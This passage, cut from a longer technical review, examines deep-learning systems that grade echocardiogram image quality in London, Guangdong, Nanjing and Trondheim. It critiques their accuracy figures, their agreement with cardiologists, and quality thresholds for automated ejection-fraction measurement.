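| Anatomical visibility | Correct axis and visible apex (6), wall between the ventricles (2), wall between the atria (2) | Left ventricle (5), right ventricle (3), sac around the heart (2) |
| Clarity | Edges of the left ventricle (4), valves (3), dividing wall (3) | Edges of the left ventricle (4), its front wall (3), its back wall (3) |
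| Depth and gain | Gain across the picture (4), no excess gain (3), few artefacts (3) | The same three items |
| Foreshortening | Apex present (4), normal shape when full (3), normal shape when emptied (3) | No apex visible when full (5) or when emptied (5) |

The foreshortening items differ because a correct parasternal slice does not include the apex. If the ventricle seems to end in a tip in that view, the tip is false and the slice is at the wrong angle.

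The criteria only partly separate image quality from view correctness. Six of the ten visibility points in the four-chamber view depend on the angle of the probe, and the other four depend on whether the dividing walls can be seen. Cutting off the apex lowers both the visibility and the foreshortening scores. Still, an operator who sees those two scores fall while clarity and gain stay high has a good reason to move the probe rather than change the machine's settings.

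The network has four parallel streams, one for each criterion. Every stream receives the same picture, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Each stream has its own convolutional and LSTM layers, and an output unit that gives a score from 0 to 1. The streams were trained together, but each could learn different patterns, such as the outline of the ventricle for foreshortening or overall brightness for gain.

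Labs and colleagues compared this design with three standard image-recognition networks, each with an LSTM layer added. The standard networks did well on some criteria and poorly on others. VGGNet, for example, scored 98.4% for depth and gain but 89.2% for foreshortening. The London network's scores were more even across the criteria, and it took 2.5 milliseconds per frame, compared with 20 to 31 for the others.

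### Who graded the London images

The images came from 11,262 patients whom experienced operators had scanned during routine care between 2010 and 2020. The team randomly selected three frames from each patient's clip, which gave 15,476 four-chamber and 18,308 parasternal frames, or 33,784 in total.

A cardiologist and an accredited annotator graded the clips. They played each one in a custom program and set a score for each criterion with a slider, according to *Automated Assessment of Echocardiographic Image Quality Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Labs, 2022), the doctoral thesis behind the project. The 23 items guided their grading, but the network learned only the four slider scores. A low clarity score therefore can't show whether the valves or the ventricle's edges were unclear.

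The team gave every frame the grade of its whole clip. If the probe slipped halfway through, sharp and blurred frames received the same label, so some of the network's apparent errors may be correct grades for individual frames.

The number of clips the experts graded is also unclear. The thesis describes a collection of 11,262 clips, but its abstract gives the number evaluated as 1,650, and a caption gives the number scored as 1,600. If the smaller figures are right, the network learned from far fewer separate judgements than the number of patients suggests.

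### What 96% accuracy means

Labs and colleagues report an average accuracy of 96.2%. Like the Vancouver group's 85%, this figure is 100% minus the average error, so the network's scores were off by about 4 points on average on a 100-point scale.

This formula overstates accuracy when most clips have similar scores. If every clip in a test deserved between 6 and 8 out of 10, a program that gave them all a 7 would never be off by more than one point. Its accuracy under the formula would be at least 90%, although the program could not tell any two clips apart.

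Labs also used networks to sort images from a public French dataset into quality classes. Accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of images put in the right class, was between 63% and 72%. This shows how much the choice of measure matters, but not that the later system was worse than reported, because the images and labels were different.

The results for the separate criteria are hard to interpret. The paper gives an accuracy for each, and also lists average errors separately for three levels of image quality:

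| Criterion | Accuracy | Average error this implies (0-to-1 scale) | Average errors listed by quality level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical visibility | 94.4% | 0.056 | 0.154 to 0.168 |
| Clarity | 96.8% | 0.032 | 0.164 to 0.184 |
| Depth and gain | 96.2% | 0.038 | 0.131 to 0.136 |
| Foreshortening | 97.4% | 0.026 | 0.190 to 0.204 |

The accuracies should be between about 80% and 87% if the listed errors are on the 0-to-1 scale, or above 97% if they are in points out of ten. The reported accuracies fit neither range, and a change of scale could not explain why foreshortening has both the highest accuracy and the largest errors. The evidence that the network grades foreshortening better than the other criteria is therefore weak.

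The way the team divided the data may also have made the test too easy. They drew three frames from each clip and put 80% of the frames in the training set and 20% in the test set. The paper does not mention keeping frames from the same patient together. If the division was random, about 96% of the test frames had at least one other frame from the same clip in the training set, with the same copied grade. A network could then do well partly by recognising the patient's heart. Labs and colleagues mention an evaluation on an external dataset but describe only the images from Imperial.

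The study also has no human benchmark, because Labs and colleagues did not report how closely the two graders agreed or ask either to regrade the clips. They suggest this for later work. The Vancouver cardiologist changed his category on nearly half the clips he regraded, so an average error of 4 points would be remarkably small by comparison. The London network may be that consistent, but copied grades and related frames are a more likely explanation for at least part of the result.

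In *Guided acquisition of high-quality Echocardiogram using deep neural networks* (Labs, Ogbuabor and colleagues, 2025), the group added the apical two-chamber view and displayed the scores over the moving image. The network took about 4 milliseconds per frame, but the average delay through the whole system was 1.28 seconds. Users of the Vancouver phone app had found a delay of up to 1.5 seconds frustrating, and an operator could tilt the probe well past the best position in that time.

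In the 2025 system, a low score is good for foreshortening, while a high score is good for the other three criteria. The system also displays the average of all four scores. The paper does not describe reversing the foreshortening score before averaging, and without that step, a more foreshortened picture would raise the average.

The team tested this system by replaying clips that an experienced clinician had recorded. They concluded that it greatly reduced the time operators needed to get a good picture, but they reported no timings with and without the tool, and no test of whether EF or any other measurement became more accurate.

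### Guangdong: a checklist that a program can calculate

*An automatic and real-time echocardiography quality scoring system based on deep learning* (Li, Liao and colleagues, December 2024) describes a system designed for measuring ejection fraction. Ten experienced echocardiographers adapted a five-level scale from the American College of Emergency Physicians. On the original scale, 2 means the images are insufficient for a diagnosis and 3 means they meet the minimum for one, with some flaws.

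The general scale's original wording leaves much to the grader's judgment. In *Novel Scoring Scale for Quality Assessment of Lung Ultrasound*, Balderston, Brittan and colleagues (2024) compared this scale, which they note nobody had rigorously validated, with one that names the landmarks a lung scan should show. On 100 lung scans, the intraclass correlation between two reviewers was 0.55 with the general scale and 0.70 with the landmark scale. This supports the idea that naming structures helps graders agree, but not strongly, because a different pair of reviewers used each scale and the confidence intervals overlap (0.40 to 0.68 and 0.59 to 0.79).

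Li and colleagues replaced the general wording with four conditions for the apical two-chamber and four-chamber views:

- The program can recognise the ventricles and atria that belong in the view.
- It can fully outline the inner and outer borders of the left ventricle's wall.
- The left ventricle is between 1.5 and 2.5 times as long as the left atrium.
- The left ventricle is clear, meaning that at least three of five blocks along its inner border are clear.

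A frame that meets all four conditions scores 5, and one that meets none scores 1. A clip's score is the average of its frames' scores.

The length ratio is mainly a check on view correctness. Suppose a left ventricle is 8.5 cm long and the atrium is 5 cm, a ratio of 1.7. If a badly angled slice shortens the ventricle to 7.3 cm and leaves the atrium unchanged, the ratio falls to 1.46 and the frame fails. Disease can also make a frame fail. If the atrium were enlarged to 6 cm, the ratio would be 1.42 even in a perfect view. Mitral regurgitation, a leak in the valve between these two chambers, can enlarge the atrium over time, and 35 of the first 65 patients in the group's tests had it. A foreshortened view of an unusually long ventricle could still pass.

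The clarity condition is fairly lenient for a system meant to support EF. A frame can meet it with two of the five blocks blurred, and whoever traces the border then has to guess where it runs through them. EF also depends mainly on the frames where the ventricle is fullest and emptiest, but because the score is averaged over the clip, a clip can score well even if one of those frames is poor.

### From outlines to a live score

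Training the Guangdong network relied more on labels of anatomy than on opinions about quality. The data came from 2,461 people scanned on several makes of machine at ten hospitals across China. Sixty ultrasound doctors traced the ventricle's inner and outer borders on 8,055 frames and drew boxes around the chambers and valves on 1,368. Two doctors labelled each case, and a senior doctor settled any differences.

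For each new frame, the program works through these steps:

1. A shared network, taken from an object-detection program called YOLOX, extracts patterns from the picture.
2. One branch names the view, so that the program knows which chambers to expect.
3. A second branch draws boxes around the chambers and valves.
4. A third branch outlines the inner and outer borders of the left ventricle.
5. Two small networks judge whether the outline is continuous and whether each of the five blocks is clear.
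6. The program checks the four conditions and produces the score.

The whole process takes about 3 milliseconds per frame on a small computer that could sit beside an ultrasound machine. A video capture card passes the live picture to the computer. Because the score comes from separate checks, the program could in principle show which condition failed.

Li and colleagues tested the boxes and outlines with intersection over union, the area that two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. The outlines of the left ventricle scored 0.81 to 0.87, the boxes around the left ventricle and left atrium 0.79 to 0.83, and the boxes around the valves below 0.7. The program named the view correctly in 96% of cases.

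The group considers the weaker valve results acceptable because the score depends on whether a structure is present, not on its exact position. This reasoning works for the valves but not for the length ratio. The program does not outline the left atrium, so it presumably takes the atrium's length from the box around it. If the true ratio is 1.6 and the box is 10% too long, the calculated ratio falls to 1.45, and the frame fails.

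A score calculated from anatomy also depends on how well the program recognizes that anatomy. If a heart is unusual, the program may fail to recognize its structures and give a clear image a low score. This can be useful for automated EF, since a program that can't find the ventricle shouldn't measure it. It is less useful if an operator takes the low score as a reason to keep scanning.

### How closely the program and doctors agreed

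The group tested the system on patients from two hospitals that had not supplied training data. This was a harder test than Vancouver's, which was limited to one hospital.

In the first test, two doctors with more than ten years' experience used the checklist to score paired two-chamber and four-chamber clips from 65 patients. A third, more senior doctor settled their disagreements. Li and colleagues compared the program's scores with the doctors' using precision and recall. For a score of 4, precision is the share of the program's 4s that the doctors also scored 4, and recall is the share of the doctors' 4s that the program also scored 4. The researchers averaged these over all the scores, giving more weight to common ones.

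Both figures were between 0.5 and 0.6 for the program against either doctor, the program against the senior doctor, and the two doctors against each other. Recall averaged in this way equals percent agreement, so the program and a doctor gave the same score to between 50% and 60% of the clips.

The paper calls this strong agreement, which seems too generous. About half the clips scored 4 and more than 95% scored at least 3, so graders would often agree by chance. If the other clips scoring at least 3 were split evenly between 3 and 5, chance agreement would be about 35%, and an observed agreement of 55% would give a kappa of only about 0.3. The program agreed with the doctors as often as they agreed with each other, but even with written criteria, two experienced doctors gave different scores to at least 40% of the clips.

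*Deep learning framework for interpretable quality control of echocardiography video* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports closer agreement for another system that scores named criteria, developed in Nanjing and Shenzhen. The system scores only four-chamber clips. A clip without a complete heartbeat scores 0. Other clips earn one point each for correct gain, suitable depth and an upright heart, and two points if the main structures are clear both when the heart is full and when it has emptied. On 203 clips, the program's scores agreed with those of a two-expert panel with a kappa of 0.79. The kappa was 0.68 on the clips that fell short of the standard, which matter most for a quality check.

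These criteria are simpler than Guangdong's, which may explain some of the difference. None of them directly measures foreshortening, because a heart can appear upright on the screen even when the slice misses its apex. The program also departs from the written protocol on some rules. The protocol allows the heart to tilt up to 20 degrees either way, but the program allows about 15 degrees one way and 5 the other, a range the team set after measuring 162 normal images.

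Du and colleagues also found that agreement depended heavily on image size. Kappa was 0.11 with images of 256 by 256 pixels, 0.55 at 416 and 0.79 at 512. They attribute the lower agreement with smaller images to the loss of fine detail, which their program needs to find small structures. The London network used 224 pixels and the Vancouver network 120. Those networks worked differently, so small image size may not affect them in the same way, but the result is a reason to test whether it does. The team seems to have used the same expert scores to choose the image size and to report the final agreement, so 0.79 may be slightly too high.

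### Low scores and disagreement about ejection fraction

Neither Du and colleagues nor the London group tested their scores against EF. Li and colleagues did so in two ways.

They first compared the program's EF with readings from the two doctors and the senior doctor in the 65 patients. The intraclass correlation across the four sets of readings was 0.82, but doctors produced three of those sets, so this figure is a poor measure of the program alone. The program's EF differed from the senior doctor's by about 5 percentage points on average, and the difference was significantly smaller in clips with high quality scores. In those clips, the correlation between the two was 0.90.

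This result arises partly because the same network outlines the ventricle for both the quality score and EF, so a frame it can't outline will tend to have both a low score and a poor measurement. The score is therefore a useful warning that this program may have measured EF poorly, but not necessarily a guide to how hard the image is for anyone else to measure.

The program may also overstate EF because it reports the highest value when a clip contains several heartbeats. Random error makes some beats look stronger than they are, so the highest value tends to be too high. The effect was probably small here, because the program's readings from two successive beats correlated at 0.95, but it could be larger in poor images.

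In the second test, two doctors measured EF by hand in another 110 patients, and the program supplied only the quality scores. This avoided using the same program for both the scores and the EF measurements. The researchers compared each score with the absolute gap between the doctors' readings. If one doctor measured 50% and the other 58%, the gap was 8 points.

The doctors tended to disagree less when the program rated the images higher (correlation −0.44, 95% confidence interval −0.58 to −0.28). Like Vancouver's link between quality scores and complete reports, this correlation is better evidence than agreement with a grader. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, cites differences between readers as large as 14% in either direction.

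The relationship is too weak to predict the gap between the doctors well for an individual patient. Squaring the correlation of 0.44 gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, so differences in the quality score accounted for about 19% of the variation in the gap (confidence interval about 8% to 34%). The rest went with things the score did not capture, perhaps including the doctors' tracing habits, their choice of frames and chance. Knowing the score would make a prediction of the gap only about 10% more precise than assuming the average gap for everyone.

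Measuring the gap between doctors also misses some errors. Both read the same recordings, so if a clip was foreshortened, they could trace the same misleading shape and agree on a wrong answer. The test is therefore better at detecting the effects of blurred borders than of wrong views. Comparing the readings with cardiac MRI, or with a second scan of the same patient by another operator, would detect more of the errors that matter.

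Most patients in the 110-patient test probably had fairly normal pumping, since average EF ranged from 59% to 69% across the diagnostic groups Li and colleagues list. Errors are more likely to change treatment when EF is around 35% or 40%, and the study gives little information about how well the score works there.

### The advice to measure only above 3.0

Li and colleagues recommend using automated EF when the quality score is above 3.0. Judging this quality gate requires knowing how much worse the measurements are below the threshold and how many patients would get no automated result.

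The 65-patient test had very few images that could answer the first question. More than 95% of the clips scored 3 or higher, so at most 6 of the 130 scored below 3. If 2 of those 6 had a seriously wrong EF, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of serious errors among such clips would run from about 4% to 78%, too wide to support a rule.

EF was more accurate in high-scoring clips, which gives the advice some support. But so few clips scored below 3 that most of the low-scoring group must have scored 3 or above. The comparison is therefore mainly between adequate and good images. It can't show how the program performs on the very poor images that a gate is supposed to catch, or whether a cutoff of 3.0 works better than 2.5 or 3.5.

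The share of clips that would pass is also uncertain, because the rule requires a score above 3.0 and the paper reports the share at 3 or above. Half the clips scored 4, and most of the rest scored either 3 or 5. The rule would reject almost no clips if nearly all of those scored 5, but almost half if nearly all scored 3. The biplane method also needs both apical views, so one poor clip could leave a patient without the measurement.

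A threshold of 3.0 is a sensible starting point because 3 was the minimum score for diagnosis on the scale that the group adapted. To test it properly, researchers would need many more poor images and would have to report both the EF error and the yield at several thresholds. Routine scans could supply the poor images, since sonographers in Norwich marked about a third of theirs as limited or non-diagnostic.

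### Predicting error and reducing it

Automated EF also varied more in low-quality images in *A deep learning-based pipeline for large-scale echocardiography data curation and measurements*, a large study that Singhal and colleagues describe. The study compared automated measurements with manual readings in 1,763 people with varied image quality and heart disease and in 1,488 healthy people, rather than across the whole database.

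A score can predict error without reducing it. Suppose two doctors' measurements differ by an average of 4 points in 80 patients with good images and 10 points in 20 patients with poor ones, for an overall average of 5.2. If a gate removes the 20 poor scans, the average falls to 4, but no measurement has improved and 20 patients have no result. Those patients benefit only if the low score leads to something better, such as a successful rescan, a contrast agent or an MRI.

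Rescanning may not make measurements more consistent, even when it improves the image. According to *Real-time deep learning-based image guiding and automated left ventricular measurements*, the same researchers had earlier shown that live feedback on the ventricle's length and foreshortening helped even experienced operators produce less foreshortened images. But the measurements people then made by hand did not vary any less. Differences in how people trace the ventricle may have hidden the benefit of a better view.

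This result is important for the Guangdong score because it shows that correcting a known cause of error does not guarantee more consistent measurements. Li and colleagues calculated their correlation from existing scans, and nobody changed an image in response to the score, so the correlation can't show what effect such changes would have had.

A direct test would randomly assign scans to be made with or without the score on the screen. Researchers would compare the EF readings with a reference that did not depend on the score, and count the patients who received no reading. *Limited Echocardiogram Acquisition by Clinicians Aided with Deep Learning* used a similar design, randomly assigning 38 medical residents to use handheld scanners for two weeks with or without probe guidance and automatic quality assessment. But its main outcome was how long they took to record five views, and they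 did all the test scans on the same person.

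## Trondheim: grading each region of the heart wall

Software from a group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim gives each part of the heart wall its own quality score, whereas the systems from London and Guangdong break quality down by criterion. The group later ran the software on thousands of old scans from the city's university hospital. The results show how quality scores relate to measurement error in ordinary patients.

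### Why one score per image is too coarse

Different measurements require different parts of the image to be visible. To calculate ejection fraction, a reader or program has to trace the whole inner border of the left ventricle. Mitral annular plane systolic excursion, another common measure of pumping, is the distance the ring around the mitral valve moves towards the apex during a beat, so only the ring has to be visible.

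If a rib's shadow hides one side of the ventricle but leaves the valve ring sharp, a single score of 3 out of 5 would be too high for measuring EF and too low for measuring the ring's movement.

Cardiologists sometimes grade regions by hand, as the Gdańsk team did with its point chart. In *Pre-Hospital Artificial Intelligence-Guided, Focused Echocardiography in Patients with Acute Chest Pain*, a cardiologist rated six wall segments in each of three apical views as good, moderate or poor. That is 18 judgements per patient, too many to make by hand during a live scan or for a large archive.

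Van De Vyver and colleagues tried to automate this work in *Regional quality estimation for echocardiography using deep learning*. They divided the apical image into eight regions. Six cover the base, middle and apex of the left ventricle's wall on each side, and the other two are the points where the valve ring meets the wall. Experts graded each region from 1 to 5.

The team deliberately left view correctness out of the grades, so a program that uses them needs a separate check on the angle.

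### Contrast, coherence and learned grades

The team compared three ways of scoring a region. The simplest uses pixel brightness. Heart muscle should look brighter than the blood beside it, so a program can outline the wall and measure how clearly the muscle differs from the blood.

The traditional measure of this is the contrast-to-noise ratio, the difference in average brightness divided by a measure of the spread. Rodriguez-Molares, Rindal and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalized Contrast-to-Noise Ratio*, showed that image processing can inflate it. They changed only the brightness curve of a test image, and the ratio rose from 0.89 to 2.29, although the dark target was no easier to detect. Their replacement, the generalized contrast-to-noise ratio (gCNR), measures how far the two sets of pixel values overlap:

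gCNR = 1 − ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

Here p₁(x) is the distribution of pixel values in the wall and p₂(x) is the distribution in the blood. The integral is the area the two curves share. gCNR is 0 if they overlap completely and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With an overlap of 0.3, gCNR is 0.7, and the best brightness threshold would put 85% of pixels on the correct side, assuming regions of equal size. Stretching the brightness scale does not change gCNR.

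The coherence method looks at how the picture was formed. An ultrasound probe contains many small elements, each of which receives the echo from a given point at a slightly different time. The machine corrects for the delays and adds the signals. If the echo really came from that point, the corrected signals line up. Noise, stray reflections and distortion by the tissue in between put them out of step. The coherence factor, in its usual form, measures how well M signals line up:

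CF = |s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M|² / [M × (|s₁|² + |s₂|² + … + |s_M|²)]

If four elements each receive a signal of +1, the factor is 16/16, or 1. If one of the four receives −1 instead, the sum falls to 2 and the factor to 4/16, or 0.25.

Ordinary stored clips don't contain the signals from the separate elements, so nobody can calculate the coherence factor from them directly. The team trained a network to predict each pixel's coherence from the finished image, then averaged the predictions over each region.

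For the last method, the team trained a network directly on the experts' regional grades. It takes an image and outputs eight scores. Unlike the contrast measure, it doesn't need another program to outline the wall first, which helps because outlining programs are most likely to fail on bad images.

### Agreement with three cardiologists

Three experienced cardiologists supplied the grades for judging the methods. The table gives the rank correlations.

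| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Contrast (gCNR) with cardiologists | 0.24 |
| Predicted coherence with cardiologists | 0.58 |
| Directly trained network with cardiologists | 0.69 |
| Cardiologists with one another | 0.63 |

The contrast measure did badly, probably because it does not account for pattern. A bright haze over the wall can increase the contrast with the blood while hiding the border that a cardiologist wants to see. A slightly misplaced outline also mixes wall and blood pixels.

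The directly trained network agreed with the cardiologists about as well as they agreed with one another. It could do so without grading more accurately than they do, because each cardiologist's grades vary somewhat at random, and the variation of both lowers the agreement between any two. If their errors were independent and similar in size, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about 0.79 with any one cardiologist, which is the square root of the 0.63 correlation between cardiologists. By that estimate, the network could still improve somewhat.

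However, the comparison covered only 10 frames from two people, with eight regions per frame, so each cardiologist gave at most 80 grades. If every region were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.55 to 0.80 for the network and 0.47 to 0.75 for the cardiologists. The true uncertainty is larger because regions from the same heart tend to resemble each other. The study supports preferring either learned method to plain contrast, but it can't show that the network matches cardiologists in general.

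The coherence method may be easier to use elsewhere despite its lower correlation. Its network learned a physical property of the signal rather than a few experts' opinions. It also scores every pixel, so a program could average the scores over any structure it can outline. The directly trained network can score only the eight regions it was trained on.

### Better agreement, but a moving average

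The team also found that automatic and manual measurements of both EF and strain agreed more closely as predicted image quality rose. This fits the warning from Nazar and colleagues that strain is particularly sensitive to poor images.

The average difference between automatic and manual readings also changed with image quality, and the team could not explain why. This means that one fixed correction may not work for all images. For example, if a program read EF 3 points too low in clear images and 1 point too low in poor ones, a hospital that added 3 points to every reading would make those from poor images 2 points too high.

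Poor image quality and foreshortening may affect strain measurements in opposite directions. *Automated quality indicators for echocardiographic recordings and measurements* reports weaker strain in images that graders rated as poorer, but stronger strain in foreshortened ones. It cites earlier work in which holding the probe one rib space too high raised strain readings by 8% to 14%. Because the Trondheim score leaves out the angle, a group of images with the same score could contain any mixture of the two effects.

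### What happens when the regional scores are averaged

The group released the directly trained network as arqee, an open-source program that can colour each region of the wall by its score. Other developers have since adopted the network. *Myocardial image quality estimation*, a worked example for the open-source ultrasound toolbox zea, runs it on an image from the public French collection CAMUS.

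Scoring each region is useful because quality can vary within a single image. In that image, the scores are 4.59, 5.21 and 3.60 along one side of the ventricle, and 2.99, 2.64 and 2.37 along the other. The two points on the valve ring score 6.01 and 4.85. The scores of 5.21 and 6.01 are above the top of the experts' scale, which is possible because the network's output is not limited to the range from 1 to 5.

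The average is 4.0 for all eight regions and 3.6 for the six wall regions. Both round to 4, which suggests a good image, although one whole side of the ventricle scored below 3. For EF, the lowest regional score or the number of poor regions might be a better guide than the average, much as the existing rule for strain counts uninterpretable segments.

The group's archive study nonetheless averaged the regional scores into one overall value for the apical views, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 5. Its results therefore show what a general quality score can predict, but not whether the regional scores would predict more.

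### Measuring an archive automatically

Many scans stored in hospitals have no recorded EF. In *A deep learning-based pipeline for large-scale echocardiography data curation and measurements*, Hu and colleagues tried to supply the missing values at St. Olav's University Hospital in Trondheim. They used 14,326 exams from 9,678 patients, recorded by 18 experienced operators in 2020 and 2021. Only 1,763 had a manual EF for comparison. The team estimated that measuring 10,000 exams by hand would take at least 800 hours.

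The software built on an earlier program from the group. In *Automatic measurements of left ventricular volumes and ejection fraction by artificial intelligence*, Olaisen, Smistad and colleagues (2023) found that the earlier program saved time without losing accuracy compared with experts. In that kind of use, an operator has just recorded the right views, whereas in an archive the software has to find them among colour images, close-ups and clips not intended for measurement.

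The software uses one network to sort the recordings by type and another to identify the view. It uses a clip only if the second network's confidence in the view is at least 0.85. When available, it uses apical clips that focus on the left ventricle, because they are less likely to be foreshortened. Otherwise, it uses the standard apical clips. None of its checks measures foreshortening directly.

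A timing network then finds the frames where the ventricle is fullest and emptiest. The software checks these frames against the electrocardiogram (the electrical recording of the heartbeat) and a formula based on heart rate. For a man with a pulse of 60, the formula puts the emptiest frame 402 milliseconds after the fullest one. If the network fails to find a frame, or picks one that is more than five frames away, the software uses the formula instead. The network failed to find the fullest frame in 17% of recordings and the emptiest in 8%.

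This fallback kept exams from being lost, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reduced accuracy. They took the formulas from a 1981 study of adolescents, while the patients in the archive averaged 67 years old.

### Two networks as a check on each other

The last check compares two outlines of the ventricle. The main network, a U-Net, classifies each pixel as cavity, muscle or something else. It is accurate on average, but it sometimes produces impossible anatomy, such as several separate atria. The second network, GraphNet, places a chain of linked points around the borders. Its outlines nearly always have the shape of a heart, though they may be in the wrong place.

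Since the two networks tend to make different mistakes, they are unlikely to agree on a wrong outline by chance. The software measures their agreement with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of first outline + area of second outline)

A perfect match scores 1. The archive study required at least 0.8, a threshold the team calls arbitrary. Two outlines of equal size can score 0.8 even when a fifth of each lies outside the other.

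Van De Vyver, Thomas and colleagues tested the idea in *Towards Robust Cardiac Segmentation using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), using scans from HUNT4, a study of volunteers from the Trøndelag region. They took 100 images on which the networks agreed closely (a Dice score above 0.9) and 100 with poor agreement (below 0.8). A clinician reviewed all 200 in mixed order. An image counted as usable if it was clear enough to measure, showed the correct view and focused on the left ventricle. Of the high-agreement images, 93 were usable, compared with 7 of the low-agreement ones.

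Most of the low-agreement images failed because they showed the wrong view. Image quality was adequate in 74 of them, but only 15 of those showed the correct view. Most of the rest showed the apical long-axis view or something close to it. The networks had never learned to outline this view, which operators sometimes record when they can't get a clear two-chamber or four-chamber picture.

When the networks disagree, the image is usually unusable, but relying on their agreement could still let many unusable images through. About 92% of all the images had high agreement and only about 2% had low agreement. If 7% of the high-agreement images and 93% of the low-agreement images were unusable, the high-agreement group contained more than three times as many unusable images (6.4% of all images against 1.9%). A threshold of 0.8 would have accepted all the unusable images in the high-agreement group.

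The two networks can also fail on the same scan, because they were trained on the same images. Van De Vyver and colleagues show an example in which both misplaced the outline on a scan recorded at greater depth than the scans in the training set.

### Which exams dropped out

Hu and colleagues traced what happened to the 1,763 hospital exams that had a manual EF:

| Reason for exclusion | Exams removed | Exams left |
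|---|---|---|
| No ordinary two-dimensional recordings | 27 | 1,736 |
| No two-chamber view found | 43 | 1,693 |
| No valid outline of the ventricle | 19 | 1,674 |
| The two networks' outlines overlapped too little | 221 | 1,453 |

The software reported that 43 exams lacked a two-chamber view, but 28 of them had one that the network had mislabeled. Comparing the outlines removed far more exams than all the other steps combined and cut the yield from 95% to 82%. The team inspected the images and found that the networks disagreed mainly where image quality was low. In the earlier HUNT4 test, wrong views had been the main cause of disagreement. The difference makes sense because the archive software had already rejected many wrong views.

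On the hospital exams, automatic EF was 2.0 points lower than manual EF on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. After the outline check rejected 221 exams, the average difference fell to 1.6 points and the standard deviation to 7.3. If the original figures cover all 1,674 exams, automatic EF in the rejected exams must have been 4 to 5 points below manual EF on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. The check therefore rejected exams that were much harder to measure.

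The check also rejected good measurements and missed bad ones. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about half of the rejected exams had an automatic EF within 10 points of the manual one, while about 18% of the exams that passed were more than 10 points away. On these estimates, the check caught about 100 of 360 large differences and rejected about 120 acceptable results.

The yield was lower in the archive as a whole. The team removed 707 exams made with a probe in the patient's esophagus, which left 13,619. According to the study's abstract, the software measured 79% of the data with high confidence, but the detailed results list 8,283 EF values (61% of these exams) and 8,868 left atrial volumes (65%). The 79% may refer to exams with at least one of the two measurements, which would fit both counts.

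A yield of 61% is probably more realistic for routine scans than 82%. Clinicians had already managed to measure the 1,763 exams used for validation, so those exams were more likely to contain both apical views. The other exams have no manual values, so the accuracy of the additional EF readings is unknown. Their overall distribution resembled that of the manual readings, but Hu and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee accuracy in individual patients.

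### Error at each level of quality

To test the software more broadly, the team added 1,488 healthy volunteers from HUNT4 to the hospital patients. Across both groups, automatic EF was on average 1.8 points lower than manual EF, with a standard deviation of 7.6. The spread was narrower in the volunteers (6.7) than in the hospital patients (8.2).

The quality score separated reliable readings from unreliable ones much more sharply. At level 1, the lowest level with enough cases to analyse, the limits of agreement were ±19.7 points around the average difference. At level 4, the highest that any exam reached, they were ±10.8 points. Ignoring the average difference, an automatic EF of 45% would be compatible with a manual reading of about 25% to 65% at level 1 and 34% to 56% at level 4. Even at level 4, the limits were slightly wider than the ±10 points that separate common treatment thresholds.

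The results by diagnosis make it less likely that this pattern arises only because patients with poor images tend to be sicker. The standard deviation was 7.6 points in patients with heart failure, 8.2 in those with an irregular rhythm and 8.9 in those with valve disease. It rose from about 5.5 for the best images to about 10 for the worst. Error therefore varied much less with diagnosis than with image quality, although broad diagnoses don't capture every difference between patients.

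Some of the extra spread in poor images may come from the manual readings. In the worst images, the software agreed slightly better with readings clinicians had made with semi-automatic tracing software than with fully manual ones, while in the best images the reverse was true. Hu and colleagues expect manual values to be less accurate when image quality is low, so a large difference doesn't always mean the automatic reading is wrong.

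The effect of poor image quality also depends on the program. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) tested a newer model, SonoBase, on 100 patients from CAMUS. Its EF estimates correlated with the reference at 0.87 overall and 0.85 in images rated poor. For another model, MedSAM2, the correlation fell to 0.73 on the poor images. The testers helped SonoBase by marking the structure to outline with a box or a point. Correlation also doesn't show how large the errors are, and even with the box, SonoBase put 16% of all patients on the wrong side of the 40% EF threshold. But the result suggests that a quality threshold chosen for one program may be too strict or too lenient for another.

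The archive study used the quality score only to group the results, not to choose which exams to measure, so it did not test the score as a quality gate. Hu and colleagues suggest using it as one but advise care, because image quality is linked to patient characteristics such as BMI. Dropping every poor scan from a research database would leave too few of the patients who are hard to scan, and the findings might not apply to them.

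### Healthy volunteers and one maker's machines

The arqee network was trained on scans of 311 HUNT4 participants, who were mostly healthy. The average EF in HUNT4 was 59%, against 46% for the hospital exams with a manual reading. A network trained on healthy hearts could mistake disease for poor image quality, for example by giving a low score to a thin, scarred wall that is faint even in a clear picture. The archive results are somewhat reassuring, because the score did separate accurate from inaccurate readings in hospital patients. However, they don't show whether the network's individual grades were right, because no cardiologist graded those images.

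The volunteers' scans were also unusually uniform. Operators had followed guidelines and adjusted the depth so that the left ventricle filled much of the picture. Van De Vyver, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *Generative augmentations for improved cardiac ultrasound segmentation using diffusion models*, tested how this affects an outlining network. One trained on HUNT4 had a Dice score of 0.95 on other HUNT4 images but 0.80 on CAMUS, and 0.73 on CAMUS images with a depth of 15 cm or more. Part of the drop occurred because the experts who labelled the two collections followed different conventions for drawing the borders.

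Much of the shortfall on CAMUS came from the lack of variety in the HUNT4 pictures. The researchers shifted, tilted and shrank these pictures and used an image generator to fill in the missing surroundings. Training on the altered pictures raised the score on CAMUS from 0.80 to 0.89. They tested outlining rather than quality grading, but the quality network was trained on pictures of the same 311 people and could have similar weaknesses.

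HUNT4 and CAMUS both used the GE Vivid E95 scanner, so that drop occurred without a change of manufacturer. All the scans in the archive study also came from GE machines, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their software on others. Manufacturers process the echoes differently, which can change the texture and contrast of the image. A hospital with other machines would need its own cardiologists to grade a sample of local images to know what a score of 3 means there.

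The same applies to the EF readings. Van De Vyver and colleagues found that the average error changed with the dataset used to train the outlining network. They propose measuring this error on a sample of local scans and subtracting it from later readings. If the error also varies with image quality, as the group's regional study suggests, the hospital would need a sample large enough to estimate the error separately for good and poor images.

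## Barcelona: two hospitals grade the same images differently

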